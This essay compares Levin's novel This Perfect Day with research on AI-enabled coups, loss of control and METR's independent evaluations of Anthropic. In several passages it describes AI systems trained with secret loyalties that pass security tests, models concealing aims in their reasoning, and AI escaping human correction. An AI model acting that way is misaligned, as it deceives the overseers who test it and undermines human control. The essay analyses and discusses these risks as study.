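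The undated review on Mal Warwick on Books contradicts itself most sharply. Warwick opens by saying that the people of Earth live under the control of an artificial intelligence. Near the end he notes in brackets that UniComp makes no decisions on its own, and four sentences later he declares that "humanity triumphs over artificial intelligence". If the bracketed remark is right, humanity has triumphed over Wei instead. Still, most members would believe the closing line on the morning after the explosion, since they have never heard of the programmers and would know only that Uni had stopped.

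### What reviewers held back

Reviewers may have kept describing the novel's society as ruled by a machine partly because they didn't want to spoil the plot. Raico's two articles are the best evidence. His 1998 article, which first appeared on LewRockwell.com and later on Mises Wire, describes a computer that decides on members' work, homes and marriages, and doesn't mention an elite. He ended his summary soon after Chip meets the secret circle, saying that was as much of the plot as he could "decently" divulge. His earlier review shows that he knew people were in charge and that he could have mentioned them without giving much away, so although his concern about spoilers encouraged him to leave them out, he didn't have to.

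A blogger who writes as Acilius says in *Christ, Marx, Wood, and Wei* that he began a review as soon as he finished the book and then abandoned it. Much of what makes the novel interesting, he explains, depends on events after its most surprising twist, so he could not discuss it without ruining the story. He suspects this is why so few people recommend the book. When he finally wrote about the twists, he put them behind a link so that readers could avoid them.

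Acilius was explaining why the novel is little known, not why people misdescribe it, but the two could easily be connected. Readers who have finished the book are best placed to correct the usual description, and they have a reason to keep quiet. Riggenbach adds that the novel had been out of print for some years before a new paperback appeared in November 2010. During that time, many people could have known it only from summaries.

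Warwick and Eijmael both reveal the programmers but still write as though the computer ruled. They can't be doing so to avoid spoiling the plot, so habit is a more likely reason. Wei doesn't explain himself to Chip until page 306. For most of the story, Uni appears to decide everything, and "Uni decides" is a convenient way to describe that world. Grossberg doesn't say why he left the programmers out.

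These readers are also very few, and several share a political outlook. Riggenbach quotes Raico's summary at length, so their accounts are not independent. Raico left the programmers out in 1998 to avoid spoiling the plot, and the publisher probably left them out of its sales description for the same reason. Nobody has measured how much such omissions affected what the wider public believes about the book.

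### Seizing power with AI

Researchers have begun to ask who would be in charge of real AI systems, and some of their answers resemble Wei's government. Levin did not make the comparisons that follow. He wrote in 1970 about an imaginary computer and made no forecast about the systems these researchers study.

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that advanced AI could allow a very small group, or even one person, to seize a state, including an established democracy. Anyone attempting a coup today needs many people to cooperate. Soldiers can refuse to fire and officials can refuse orders, so a plan that disgusts enough of them will fail. If a head of state or a general could replace these people with AI systems that obeyed only him, he would no longer need their cooperation.

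Wei no longer needs most people's cooperation to rule, because Uni controls and kills members without any guard or executioner having to agree. But he still relies on Dover and the other programmers, and Chip brings him down as a trusted member of that small group.

The paper also warns about secret loyalties. The head of an AI project could have a system trained to serve him while it appears to serve everyone. The paper's example is a military robot that passes its security tests and later takes part in a coup. The danger grows once AI systems help build their successors, because a secretly loyal system could pass its loyalty on.

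UniComp is similar, since the Family supposedly owns it but only Wei can program it. Testers might discover the robot's hidden behaviour by trying enough situations. Uni, however, behaves in much the same way every day, and studying its decisions would reveal a preference for efficiency but not who put it there. To find Wei, an investigator would have to ask who can change the program.

Davidson and his colleagues also worry about exclusive access. Senior people in a company or government might keep the strongest systems for themselves and use them to design weapons, plan strategy, persuade the public and break into computers. Each advantage would help them gain the next, until nobody else could stop them. Wei has an extreme form of this monopoly, because the world state merged all its supercomputers into the one he controls. AI companies in 2026 still have strong rivals, and a rival with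 a comparable system could help expose or resist a plot.

The novel is little help in judging how likely such a seizure is, because its action begins 141 years after the Unification and Levin says very little about how Wei came to control the machine. He shows how a ruler might keep such power, while the 2025 paper is mainly about how someone might get it.

A 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *How should we update on AI enabled coups post Mythos*, discusses Claude Mythos, a model that the AI company Anthropic at first restricted to selected organisations because it was so good at hacking. The post predicts that rival companies will reach the same level, and eventually so will the makers of open models, which anyone can download. A small group could then attack important digital infrastructure faster and with less expertise than before, and it might not need overwhelming force if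 it caused enough disruption at the right moment.

The spread of these models would weaken any one group's monopoly, but it would also give many more groups the means to do damage. In the novel, Chip's small group brings down a world government with explosives because everything depends on one computer without backups. Chip does not govern afterwards, though, and a group that wanted power would still have to take control once the systems had failed.

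To prevent coups, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend that AI projects enforce rules against using AI to stage them, check their systems for secret loyalties and share their strongest systems among several parties. They also want governments to buy AI for critical work from more than one independent supplier. Any of these measures would cause problems for Wei, and sharing control of Uni would end his rule.

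But the safeguards depend on who runs them. When *AI-Enabled Coups* appeared on the forum LessWrong, one reader commented that leaders might use the danger of such coups as an excuse to install their own allies as supervisors of AI laboratories. The reader raised this as a possibility rather than a prediction. Wei does something similar when he places Dover among the people trying to overthrow him.

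### An AI that nobody controls

Many AI researchers worry about a different outcome, usually called loss of control, in which an AI system pursues aims that no person gave it and people can no longer correct or stop it. A system is called misaligned if its aims differ from those its developers intended.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, ran a pilot study of this risk in early 2026. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including the unedited reasoning the models write before answering. That reasoning might contain signs of an aim that a model conceals in its final answer.

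Levin's novel does not address this danger. UniComp never resists Wei or acquires a purpose of its own, and Wei's claim to make the ultimate decisions depends on its obedience. A reader can't conclude that real systems will be equally obedient, because Levin wrote UniComp to be obedient.

The two dangers can also call for opposite remedies. Restricting a powerful system to a few trusted people may make it less likely to escape human control, but if those people are like Wei, it gives them the position they want. Sharing the system more widely protects against such people but creates more places where something could go wrong. Outside inspection is attractive partly because it could help with both problems without anyone having to share the system.

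### Inspectors inside Anthropic

On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced such an arrangement with METR. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company explains that it wants to be publicly accountable but can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it is commercially sensitive or could help malicious people. Evaluators will therefore see this information and publish reasoned conclusions about the risks. Anthropic says they need both expertise and independence, so they should not own shares in the company they evaluate.

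Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, for the French technology site Clubic, that six METR staff received access comparable to an employee's and that Anthropic can't veto their findings. They work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). In the same article, Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, said that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

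On Papa Jan's tour, Chip saw the real memory banks but not the people who used them, which shows why the kind of access matters. Evaluators who work among a company's staff have a better chance of learning who gives a system its instructions. However, METR's published reviews of Anthropic cover misalignment and AI that speeds up AI research. Checking whether a leader secretly controls the models would be a separate task.

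The first results show that inspectors can publicly disagree with the company they inspect. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, the evaluators agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

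A companion report, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), shows the main limit. Anthropic may remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions, announce that it had left evidence out, and list the important items it could and couldn't discuss. Outsiders therefore know that evidence is missing, but they have to trust METR's judgement of what it means.

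An earlier review shows that formal rights alone don't determine what a company removes. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under older terms that allowed Anthropic to block publication entirely. They still called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and Anthropic removed nothing. But they had seen only the internal risk report, so there was much less confidential material to remove than in November.

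A month before the new terms, SE Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff and is too close to the company. METR acknowledges that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. But METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states that it accepts no payment for its risk assessments, though companies give it access to their models and free use of them.

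Gyges's most serious objection is that Anthropic can withdraw any authority METR has. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks, but a bank can't remove its supervisors. The October terms ended Anthropic's veto over what METR publishes but gave METR no legal right to stay inside the company.
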